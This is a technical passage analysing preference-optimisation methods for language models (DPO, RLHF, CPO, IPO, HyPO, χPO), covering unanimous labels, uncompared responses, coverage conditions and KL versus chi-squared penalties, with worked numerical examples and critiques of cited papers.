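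Chen and colleagues provide the better evidence that DPO seldom reverses a wrong ranking. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, for five epochs on a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. They also derive that the ranking of a pair flips only once its loss falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of the loser. This threshold is 0.05 for $c = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, and about 0.01 (own calculation) for a pair one standard deviation out in Yang and colleagues' data, with $c$ near 47 and $\beta = 0.1$.

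At $\beta = 0.1$, a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of 46, as in the extreme policy from the start of this section. Only the unlimited push from a unanimous label would make DPO correct such a ranking, so early stopping, which protects the policy from that push, also prevents the correction. RLHF has the same problem. Chen and colleagues measured how often tuned models give the winner the higher probability. In one dataset, Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, did so on 40% of pairs, and Tülu 2 DPO 7B, which was trained with DPO, did so on 42%. Perfect optimisation would have raised either model to about 99% at a moderate $\beta$.

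### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ask for the right ranking explicitly. Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO) adds a third term to the RLHF objective, a weight $\gamma$ times the average of $\delta_\pi$ over the preference pairs. From the conditions for an optimum, and with one approximation, Yang and colleagues derive a loss that differs from DPO's by a margin:

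$$L_{\text{CPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi - m)\big], \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{p_w} + \frac{1}{p_l}\right).$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the reference policy's probabilities for the winner and the loser. The approximation replaces the optimal policy's probabilities in the exact condition with these. Developers can therefore compute the margins once, before training. At $\gamma = 0$, the loss is the same as DPO's.

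If the two responses in the example with $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ are the only ones, the two reciprocals add up to 22.1. With Bradley-Terry labels, CPO then ends at $\delta = -2 + 22.1\gamma$, which is positive for any $\gamma$ above 0.09. At $\gamma = 0.25$, the value in Yang and colleagues' main experiments, the winner's probability is 0.97 (own calculation), so CPO works as they intended for labels of this kind.

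When the label is unanimous, the CPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, because it is just the DPO loss shifted to the right. The margin therefore adds to the push to widen the gap and does not limit it. CPO also introduces into RLHF the divergence that a single vote causes in DPO. For any positive $\gamma$, the objective behind CPO has no maximum, because $-\gamma\log\pi(y_l|x)$ grows without limit as the loser's probability goes to zero, while the KL penalty stays bounded (own calculation).

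A response of several hundred words can easily have a probability below $e^{-100}$, so its reciprocal in the margin would be far larger than everything else in the loss. A working implementation presumably rescales it.

A second version, E-CPOC, replaces the extra term with a hard constraint that $\delta_\pi$ be at least some chosen value for every pair. This problem does have a finite solution when the rewards are finite. Yang and colleagues derive a loss from it that deliberately overshoots, because they assume the least helpful reward difference, zero. If the example requires $\delta$ to be at least 0.5, the exact solution is 0.5, but E-CPOC with Bradley-Terry labels ends near 1.5 (own calculation). Their guarantee for E-CPOC assumes labels sampled from the true preferences, and under that assumption DPO would also have stopped at the RLHF optimum. They have not yet tested E-CPOC in experiments.

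Yang and colleagues tested CPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO, and its win rate on the harder benchmark Arena-Hard was 32.6%, against 28.9%. The differences were much larger with a bad reference model, which they made by fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then ran both methods on the rest. CPO's length-corrected win rates were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%, against 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% for DPO.

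That is good evidence that a margin helps when the starting model has learned bad habits, but weaker evidence for their explanation. They also tried raising every negative reference gap to zero before running ordinary DPO. This removes the condition they blame, yet it reached only 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. None of the experiments includes a two-stage RLHF run either. The formula for $\delta^*$ predicts that RLHF would inherit the same bad habits from the same reference, so the gap between CPO and DPO does not show that DPO and RLHF are no longer equivalent.

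## Three responses, one of them never compared

Unanimous labels push the best-fitting reward difference to infinity. A response missing from the data causes a different problem, even when the votes are mixed. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, and $\beta$ is 1. People who compare A with B choose A 80% of the time, and nobody compares C with anything.

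The votes are the same as in the earlier example with two responses, and so is the DPO loss. It is lowest, at 0.500, when A is four times as probable as B, and the probability of C appears nowhere in it. If C has probability $q$, the other two share the rest in the ratio of four to one:

$$\pi = \big(0.8(1-q),\; 0.2(1-q),\; q\big).$$

Every $q$ below 1 gives the same loss of 0.500. If $q$ is above 0.58, A is less probable than under the reference policy, even though it won four out of five comparisons (own calculation).

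*C2-DPO* (2025) describes this problem as one equation with two unknown probabilities. The solutions form a line, along which the probabilities of both the winner and the loser can shrink towards zero while the loss stays at its minimum. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this "likelihood underdetermination".

### The same freedom in a reward model

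A separate reward model fitted to these votes assigns a score to each of the three responses. The votes determine only that A's score exceeds B's by $\ln 4$, which leaves two degrees of freedom. One is a harmless constant shift of all three scores, which statisticians usually remove with a convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) studies such conventions, including requiring a weighted sum of the scores to be zero. For convenience, we centre the scores of A and B on zero, so that $r_A = \ln 2$ and $r_B = -\ln 2$.

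No convention can settle the score of C relative to the other two, because no comparison connects them. Call this score $c$. The second stage of RLHF multiplies the equal reference probabilities by $e^{r}$, which gives weights of 2, 1/2 and $e^c$, so

$$q = \frac{e^{c}}{2.5 + e^{c}}, \qquad c = \ln\frac{2.5\,q}{1-q}.$$

Each finite score for C therefore corresponds to exactly one $q$ between 0 and 1, and $q = 0$ corresponds to a score of minus infinity. The table shows examples (own calculation).

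| Score of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 |
| −0.69 (same as B) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0 (midway) | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| 0.69 (same as A) | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.022 | 0.889 |

All five reward models fit the votes equally well, and all five policies minimise the DPO loss. So far, neither method has an advantage over the other.

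### What gradient descent picks

Where training ends depends on how the model sets the value that the data leave open. Suppose the policy is tabular, with one logit per response, and all three logits start at zero, which reproduces the reference policy. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That sum is the same for A and B, so it cancels from their ratio, and the loss depends only on the difference between their logits. Each step of gradient descent then raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, and C's logit never moves. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) derives the same cancellation and the same equal and opposite updates for the output layer of a language model.

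Training stops when the logits of A and B are $\ln 2$ and $-\ln 2$. The weights of A, B and C are then 2, 1/2 and 1, so DPO ends at probabilities of 0.571, 0.143 and 0.286 (own calculation). C loses some probability even though its logit stays at zero, because the sum of the weights rises from 3 to 3.5.

We can also fit a tabular reward model to the same votes, with all scores starting at zero. The loss has the same form, so A's score rises to $\ln 2$, B's falls to $-\ln 2$, and C's stays at zero. An exact second stage then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.571, 0.143 and 0.286 again. The two methods agree at other values of $\beta$ too, because tabular DPO follows the same path as the tabular reward model, with a step size multiplied by $\beta^2$. At $\beta = 0.1$ both give C a probability of about 0.001 (own calculation), even though no one has voted against it, because A takes almost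 all of the probability.

The agreement depends on where training starts. DPO normally starts at the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero, but a reward model with a newly attached output layer can start with any scores. If C starts with a score of 1 and A and B start at 0, C's score stays at 1 throughout training, and RLHF gives C a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.286 (own calculation).

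Leaving C midway between A and B is sensible, but only a guess. If C's true score is −3, the policy that both methods reach falls 0.54 short of the best possible value of the penalised objective. If the true score is 3, it falls 1.01 short (own calculation). More votes on A and B would not reduce either shortfall. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly notes that the DPO objective does not explicitly raise the probability of good responses that are missing from the comparisons.

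Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment of this kind in *The Importance of Online Data*. They used 500 responses with true rewards between −10 and 10, drew 10,000 preference pairs from the first 250, and trained DPO with an independent parameter for each response. They report that the average probability of the 250 unseen responses rose, which the argument above rules out.

With plain gradient descent on softmax logits and a uniform start, the probability of the unseen response can only fall. The updates to the two responses in each pair cancel, so the average logit of the seen responses does not change. Spreading those logits around a fixed average raises the sum of their exponentials, which leaves a smaller share of the probability for the unseen response (own calculation). The experiment must have used a different setup, perhaps another starting policy or an optimiser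 that scales each parameter's steps separately.

A different reference policy can make C's probability rise. If the reference gives A 0.1, B 0.8 and C 0.1, C rises from 0.1 to 0.143 with the same votes on A and B, because B loses more probability than A gains. In the three-response example, C gains whenever the reference makes B more than twice as probable as A (own calculation). Tabular RLHF that starts from zero scores gives the same result, so a rise in the probability of unseen responses is not in itself evidence against DPO.

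### When the two models guess differently

Real reward models turn the prompt and response together into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and a final linear layer converts this into a score. They don't keep a separate score for each response, so a response that nobody compared gets its score from its resemblance to responses that people did compare.

Suppose the representations of A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that of C is (0.9, 0.1), so C resembles A. If only the final layer is trained and its weights start at zero, they end at $\ln 2$ and $-\ln 2$. C's score is then 0.55, and its probability under RLHF is 0.41. If C instead resembles B, with a representation of (0.1, 0.9), its score is −0.55 and its probability is 0.19 (own calculation).

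DPO on a language model treats C differently. Suppose each response is a single token and we again train only the final layer. The model chooses the token from a representation of the prompt alone, so all three responses share that representation, and each token has its own row of weights. C is never compared, so its row does not change, and DPO gives C a probability of 0.286 whichever response it resembles. Both methods use the same votes, reference policy and $\beta$, and both reach the lowest possible loss, but they end at different policies.

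Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume one-token responses, fixed hidden representations and training data that both the implicit and the explicit reward model can rank perfectly. The difference in implicit reward between two unseen responses then stays at zero throughout training, so the implicit reward model ranks them no better than chance. The explicit reward model eventually ranks correctly every unseen pair that the maximum-margin linear separator of the training data ranks correctly. How many pairs that includes depends on how well the representations capture what people care about.

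DPO and two-stage RLHF give different results when their models fill in the missing value differently. Having many minimisers is not enough to cause this, because both methods have the same set.

With longer responses and every parameter free to change, DPO also affects unseen responses, because their probabilities depend on the same weights as those of the training responses. Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one wording had apparently lowered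 the probability of another with the same meaning.

This clearly shows that the two models can generalize differently, but the explicit model doesn't always generalize better. When Razin and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, the implicit models did at least as well as the explicit ones. They also measured only how well the models rank given responses. A reward model that ranks well can still give one bad response too high a score, and reinforcement learning might then find that response.

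### The counterexample of Xu and colleagues

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim in Theorem 4.1, that the policies RLHF can reach from a dataset are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. DPO would then have all of RLHF's solutions and others that RLHF could never produce.

The first half of the proof uses the same argument as Proposition 4. The second half needs only one DPO solution that RLHF can't reach, and Xu and colleagues construct it with three responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero. The dataset contains a single preference, for the first response over the second. For a policy that gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is lowest whenever $b = 0$. Even a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0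 and 0.9 therefore minimises the loss. RLHF multiplies each response's reference probability by a finite number, so the third response stays at zero and the final probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.

This construction requires the reference policy to give the third response zero probability, but it doesn't require a unanimous vote. With an 80% preference and the same reference, RLHF gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, while the DPO loss still allows any probability for the third response. If the reference instead gives the third response 0.001 and splits the rest equally, RLHF can also give it a probability of 0.9, provided that the reward model scores it about 8.6 above the first response. With no limit on the scores, the two methods then have the same set of solutions, so one set is no longer a proper subset of the other (own calculation).

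The derivation of DPO assumes that every response has nonzero probability, as it does in a softmax language model. With a reference probability of exactly zero, the implicit reward of the third response is $\log(0.9/0)$, which is infinite. The counterexample also shows only that the bad policy minimises the loss, and ordinary training would not find that policy. A tabular policy that starts at this reference and follows the gradient keeps the third response at zero, so DPO also ends at 1, 0 and 0 (own calculation).

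Song and colleagues object that the construction allows DPO's reward to have arbitrarily large errors, and that a truly certain preference requires an infinite true reward, which they consider unnatural. They admit that RLHF would fail in the same way if the learned reward for the third response grew without limit. In practice this is unlikely, because developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores, whereas nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit reward. Their own theorems use coverage conditions to separate the methods without large errors on the responses that the reference produces.

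The objection weakens the theorem more than it weakens the warning. If C's score is 8.6 above A's, the implied odds that people would choose C over A are more than 5,000 to one. A developer who inspects a reward model might notice such a score and clip it. DPO reaches the same policy only with the same implicit reward, but developers don't usually compute that reward for a response outside the data.

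*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a similar counterexample in which the data come from the reference model and contain no sampling error. People slightly prefer the first response to the second and strongly prefer both to the third, which the reference model never produces. A policy can achieve a lower DPO loss than the reference model and still produce the third response most of the time. Even unlimited data from the reference model would not prevent this, because the third response would never appear in a comparison.

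Xu and colleagues also trained small neural networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the preference data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but PPO gave them low probabilities and found the best policy. Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which PPO applies to responses it generates during training.

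That explanation is incomplete. An exact second stage with the KL penalty, applied to DPO's implicit reward, returns the DPO policy. The two runs can therefore have produced different policies only because the reward model's errors differed from DPO's, or because one of the runs stopped before its optimum. The doubling probably came from the weights the network shares across responses, since a tabular policy that started near uniform could not have produced it (own calculation).

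### IPO with a missing response

The finite target of IPO does not help with a missing response, as Azar and colleagues show in Appendix A.2 of their own paper. Their example has three responses, a uniform reference policy and a sampling distribution $\mu$ that gives the first two a probability of 1/2 each and the third zero. The IPO loss then fixes only the ratio of the first two,

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y_1 \succ \mu) - p(y_2 \succ \mu)}{\beta}\Big),$$

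and every policy with this ratio is a global minimum. With an 80% preference for A and $\beta = 1$, the win rates of A and B against $\mu$ are 0.65 and 0.35. The ratio is therefore $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, and C may again have any probability below 1 (own calculation).

The objective from which Azar and colleagues derive the loss has a single optimum, because it includes C's win rate against $\mu$. The data don't contain this win rate, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the optimal probability of C lies between 0.23 and 0.45. The IPO loss doesn't impose even these bounds, and a policy that answers C 99% of the time can still minimise it. A tabular policy trained by gradient descent from the reference would instead end with C at 0.331, which is exactly the optimum if C wins half its comparisons (own calculation). In both IPO and DPO, gradient descent treats an unseen response as average.

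Azar and colleagues prove that the minimiser is unique if $\mu$ gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy, and they search only among policies that also cover exactly those responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* likewise assumes that $\mu$ covers every response, so that the solution is unique. Both results concern the loss averaged over the whole sampling distribution, but a finite dataset can miss responses that the distribution covers. If $\mu$ is uniform over three responses, five independently drawn pairs leave out C about 2% of the time (own calculation).

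### Filling the gap with ties

Guo and colleagues propose determining the missing value explicitly. They show that the DPO loss, averaged over the whole sampling distribution, has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. One term raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often it wins. The other keeps the policy near the reference and does not use the labels. Standard DPO estimates both terms from labelled pairs only, but the second can also include responses that nobody has compared.

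For any two responses, this second term equals the DPO loss of a tied vote, up to a constant (own calculation). Extending it to C therefore acts like adding ties between C and each of the others, which is enough to determine C's probability. Guo and colleagues prove that if an optimum exists, the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability is the same for all unseen responses. Responses that win more than half their comparisons have a higher ratio, and those that lose more than half have a lower one.

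A language model has too many unseen responses to include one by one, so Guo and colleagues group them into a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so computing it takes no extra sampling.

The ties also change the result for A and B. In the three-response example, with the second term spread evenly over all pairs and given a weight of 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.71, 0.07 and 0.22. This makes A about ten times as probable as B, whereas the votes give a ratio of four. A weight of 1.45 restores the ratio of four and gives 0.571, 0.143 and 0.286, the same policy that gradient descent reached without ties. If the vote for A is unanimous, a finite solution exists only if the weight exceeds 1.125 (own calculation). Guo and colleagues recognise that an optimum may not exist, and their practical version is guaranteed to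 have one only for suitable settings.

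## A reference model that rarely produces some responses

When a dataset lacks a response, it is usually because the reference model rarely produces it. Developers often collect preference pairs by sampling two responses from the reference model and asking an annotator which is better. Annotators will almost never see a response with a probability of one in a million, but training can still make it common. Song and colleagues used the concept of coverage to argue that reinforcement learning handles this danger better than DPO.

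### Three grades of coverage

Coverage concerns the ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. If the ratio is 50, the policy produces the response 50 times as often as the reference does. When the preference pairs are sampled from the reference, an error in that response's estimated reward carries 50 times as much weight under the trained policy as it did in the data.

*Global coverage* requires that the ratio never exceed a constant $K_{\text{all}}$, for any policy and any response. For every response, there is a policy that always gives it, so the reference must give every response a probability of at least $1/K_{\text{all}}$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ responses of 20 tokens, so $K_{\text{all}}$ is at least that large (own calculation).

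*Coverage within a KL ball* applies only to policies whose KL divergence from the reference is below some radius. Its constant, $K_{\text{ball}}$, is never larger than $K_{\text{all}}$. *Single-policy coverage* applies to only one policy, normally the best one.

These numbers can differ greatly. Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.4995 each and C only 0.001. Then $K_{\text{all}}$ is 1,000. No policy in a KL ball of radius 0.1 can raise C above 0.0375, so $K_{\text{ball}}$ is about 37. If A's reward exceeds the rewards of both B and C by $\ln 4$ and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.80, and its largest ratio to the reference is only 1.6 (own calculation).

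### A policy that fits the data and leaves the reference

Xu and colleagues' counterexample allowed DPO's implicit reward to be wrong by any amount, and Song and colleagues wanted one with bounded error. They assume that DPO has learned well enough that the squared error of its implicit reward, once the constant for the prompt is added, averages at most $\varepsilon$ over responses from the reference model. This assumption favors DPO, because the Bradley-Terry loss can only determine differences between rewards.

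In their example, the reference produces A and B but never C. Start from the optimal policy and lower the implicit rewards of A and B by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ each. The average squared error is then $\varepsilon$, and the predicted preference between A and B stays the same because both rewards moved together. Lowering the implicit rewards also multiplies the probabilities of A and B by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and the lost probability goes to C. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, C's probability is 9.5% at $\beta = 1$ and 63% at $\beta = 0.1$ (own calculation). Since the reference never produces C, any probability on C makes the KL divergence infinite and the penalised objective minus infinity.

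Song and colleagues make the same argument against IPO, with essentially the example that Azar and colleagues had put in their own appendix.

### The two guarantees

The positive results start from an inequality that holds for both methods. Let $\hat\pi$ be the optimal policy for a learned reward $\hat r$, let $r^*$ be the true reward, and let $J$ be the penalised objective under the true reward. Then

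$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\,y'\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\big(r^*(y)-\hat r(y)\big) - \big(r^*(y')-\hat r(y')\big)\Big].$$

So the learned policy can only do worse than the other policy if the reward is wrong about responses that one of the two produces. But training measures the error on responses from the reference. The average squared error on two draws from the policies is at most $K^2$ times the average on two draws from the reference, where $K$ bounds both policies' probability ratios to the reference. The root-mean-square error is therefore at most $K$ times as large.

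For DPO, nothing limits where $\hat\pi$ might be, so $K$ has to cover every policy, and the loss is of order $K_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that every learned reward lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, and prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

They use Jensen's inequality to bound the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference, but a shorter argument works. The RLHF policy scores at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference, whose penalty is zero. The policy's penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ therefore can't exceed the reward it gains over the reference, which is at most $2R'$ (own derivation). RLHF's loss is then of order $K_{\text{ball}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, for a ball of radius $2R'/\beta$.

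### Where the restraint comes from

The KL penalty in RLHF is an average over responses that the current policy generates. Suppose training has raised the probability of C from 0.001 to 0.5. Half of the samples are now C, and each receives a penalty of $\beta\ln 500$, or about $6.2\beta$. The reward model's score for C is fixed, so unless it is high enough to offset this penalty, the next updates make C rarer again. DPO computes probability ratios only for the responses in its pairs, which don't include C, so the loss doesn't change however common C becomes.

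Fresh samples alone would not be enough, because DPO's implicit reward for C would exactly cancel the KL penalty (own calculation). The penalty works in RLHF because the reward for C has a limit and doesn't rise with C's probability.

### How much the bounded reward explains

Song and colleagues apply this limit to RLHF but not to DPO. In an appendix, they show that DPO has the same guarantee as RLHF if one first discards every policy with a KL divergence above $2R'/\beta$ and then minimises the DPO loss. The separation therefore comes from pairing a bounded reward class with an unbounded policy class, which violates the equivalence's original condition that the two classes match.

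Their defence is that developers already clip explicit rewards, while no natural class of policies has a bounded implicit reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason such a class is hard to build. The true reward equals the implicit reward plus an unknown constant for each prompt, so clipping the implicit reward can exclude the right policy. One could instead limit the differences in implicit reward between responses, but that would require checking every pair of responses the model might write. Huang, Zhan and colleagues make this point about their own variant of DPO, but it also applies to the original.

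The infinite divergence is harder to defend, because a softmax language model gives every string some probability. With no zero probabilities, $K_{\text{all}}$ is finite, so DPO has a guarantee too, and the advantage of RLHF's guarantee nearly disappears. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ball has a radius of 20. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability $10^{-6}$ has a divergence of only 13.8, so it is inside the ball. $K_{\text{ball}}$ equals $K_{\text{all}}$ unless the reference gives some response a probability below $2\times10^{-9}$. Even if the rarest response has a probability of $e^{-100}$, $K_{\text{ball}}$ is about a fifth of $K_{\text{all}}$ (own calculation).

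Song and colleagues give an example with a small but nonzero probability, although they use it to make a different point, about the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. The reference gives one response a probability of $1/n^4$, and the learned reward for that response is too high by $n$, so the average squared error is $1/n^2$. At $n = 20$ and $\beta = 1$, the response has a probability of about 6 in a million and the average squared error is 0.0025. If all the true rewards are equal, the resulting policy gives this response 99.97% of the time (own calculation). This could in principle happen with a language model, and a reward model that made the same error would lead RLHF to the same policy.

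A bounded reward also gives more useful protection than the KL bound does. RLHF multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and divides by the average of these factors, so no response can become more than $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as likely. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is $e^{20}$, and a response that starts at $e^{-100}$ can't rise above $e^{-80}$. DPO could bring the same response to 50% with an implicit reward about 10 above that of the alternatives. But bad behaviour can usually be worded in many ways. If the reference produces a kind of bad answer one time in a million, counting all wordings, and the reward model scores every wording 2 points too high, RLHF raises its probability to 99.8% (own calculation).

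In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) question whether DPO would ever output the bad policy that Song and colleagues prove exists among those that fit the data. For a tabular policy this doubt is justified, because gradient descent from a reference that makes A and B equally likely only makes C rarer (own calculation). Networks that share weights between responses can behave differently, as in Xu and colleagues' toy problem. Gopalan and colleagues also argue that poor coverage can't explain every failure, because DPO can fail even with a uniform reference when the policy class is too narrow.

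### When responses share features

Sharing weights can also help. Song and colleagues consider a model in which each response has a list of numerical features, and its true reward and its logit under the policy are each a weighted sum of those features. The data then need to cover the features, but not necessarily every response.

Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), a uniform reference and comparisons between the first two only. The reward is linear in the features, so the second response's reward is halfway between the other two. If the comparisons show that the second response's reward is higher than the first's by some amount, the third's must be higher than the second's by the same amount. The standard measure of coverage for linear models is how far a response's features extend beyond those in the data. With equal numbers of the first two responses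 in the data, this measure is 2 for each of them and 10 for the third, whereas the third's probability ratio against the data would be infinite because it never appears there (own calculation).

Song and colleagues claim that DPO then raises the probability of the best response, which is missing from the data, and lowers the probabilities of both responses that annotators saw. But the reward weights printed in their proof, 10 and 1, give rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1, which makes the missing response the worst and lowers its probability. The weights are probably swapped. With weights of 1 and 10, and $\beta = 1$, the missing response's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.99 and the other two fall (own calculation), as Song and colleagues claim.

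They also simulated this with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 preference pairs drawn from the first 50 responses. The best response was not among those 50. Under both DPO and two-stage RLHF, its probability rose while the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Razin and colleagues, in which DPO learned nothing about unseen responses, because the policy in that theorem doesn't represent similarity between responses. In Song and colleagues' setting, the policy and the reward model use the same features, so their classes match and they generalize to unseen responses in the same way.

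### HyPO

Filtering out every policy that is too far from the reference isn't practical for a language model. Song and colleagues replace the filter with a penalty and call the result hybrid preference optimization (HyPO):

$$L_{\text{HyPO}}(\pi) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each HyPO training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs. It also samples new responses from the current policy and uses their probabilities under the policy and the reference to estimate the gradient of the KL term. These responses need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model, but it loses DPO's advantage of not having to generate text during training.

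Even a very small $\lambda$ determines the probability that the pairs do not. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, HyPO picks the policy closest to the reference among those that minimise the DPO loss. For the reference that gives A and B 0.4995 each and C 0.001, with 80% of votes for A over B and $\beta = 1$, that policy gives C a probability of 0.0012 (own calculation). A larger $\lambda$ also pulls A and B back towards the reference, so in effect HyPO penalises divergence twice.

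In 2024, Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries. With Pythia 2.8B, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% for DPO to 50.5% for HyPO, and the KL divergence from the reference fell from 69.0 to 49.0. With Pythia 1.4B, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% and the divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1. When they trained the larger model for five epochs instead of one, HyPO again stayed closer to the reference than DPO.

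They also tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat data. HyPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a multi-turn chat test scored out of ten, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09.

These results show that DPO drifts in practice and that penalising the drift helps, but not that unseen responses cause the damage. The TL;DR comparison also uses only one DPO setting per model, so a larger $\beta$ might have achieved some of the same improvement. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO still has a lower win rate than PPO, which their theory doesn't explain, and suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better.

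### Why KL is a weak penalty

So far the argument has treated the KL penalty as RLHF's safeguard. Huang and colleagues argue that it is a poor one for either method. Ideally, the penalty would grow with the damage that reward errors can do. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error of a reward model on a policy's responses satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\text{error}| \;\le\; \sqrt{K_\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\text{error}^2\big]}, \qquad K_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

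The coefficient $K_\pi$ is an averaged form of single-policy coverage, and equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-1\Big)^2\right].$$

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it can stay small even when a ratio becomes enormous. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to 50%, the KL divergence is 6.2 and the chi-squared divergence is about 125,000 (own calculation). Song and colleagues conjectured that single-policy coverage would not be enough for RLHF, because a policy with a bounded KL divergence can still have an exponentially large ratio.

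Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) puts the stronger penalty into DPO. The logarithm in DPO's implicit reward comes from the KL penalty. With the sum of the KL and chi-squared penalties, the same derivation gives $\phi(z) = z + \log z$ in place of $\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio. The loss becomes

$$L_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\mathrm{clip}\Big[\beta\,\phi\Big(\tfrac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\Big) - \beta\,\phi\Big(\tfrac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big]\right)\right],$$

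where the clip keeps the difference between $-2R$ and $2R$, and the true rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Huang and colleagues keep the KL part because a pure chi-squared penalty can make the best policy give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the derivation then breaks down.

For large ratios, $\phi$ grows like $z$, so a high reward raises a response's probability far less than under a KL penalty. The optimal policy's ratio is at most $1 + R/\beta$, while under a KL penalty it can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are 11 and 22,000. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores C one point above A and B, and the reference produces C once in a thousand times. C can then rise to 96% under the KL penalty, but only to 0.9% under the combined penalty (own calculation). If C really is better, the combined penalty misses the opportunity, but annotators would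 have seen so few examples of C that the data would contain little evidence of this.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Let $J$ now be the expected true reward without any penalty. For $n$ preference pairs and any comparison policy $\pi$, Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable $\beta$ and a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{K_\pi\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

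Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $\lesssim$ ignores constant factors. The bound includes only the comparison policy's coverage, so responses that this policy never gives can't weaken it. The suitable $\beta$ depends on $K_\pi$, which a developer doesn't know. If the developer instead sets $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the bound contains $K_\pi$ in place of $\sqrt{K_\pi}$.

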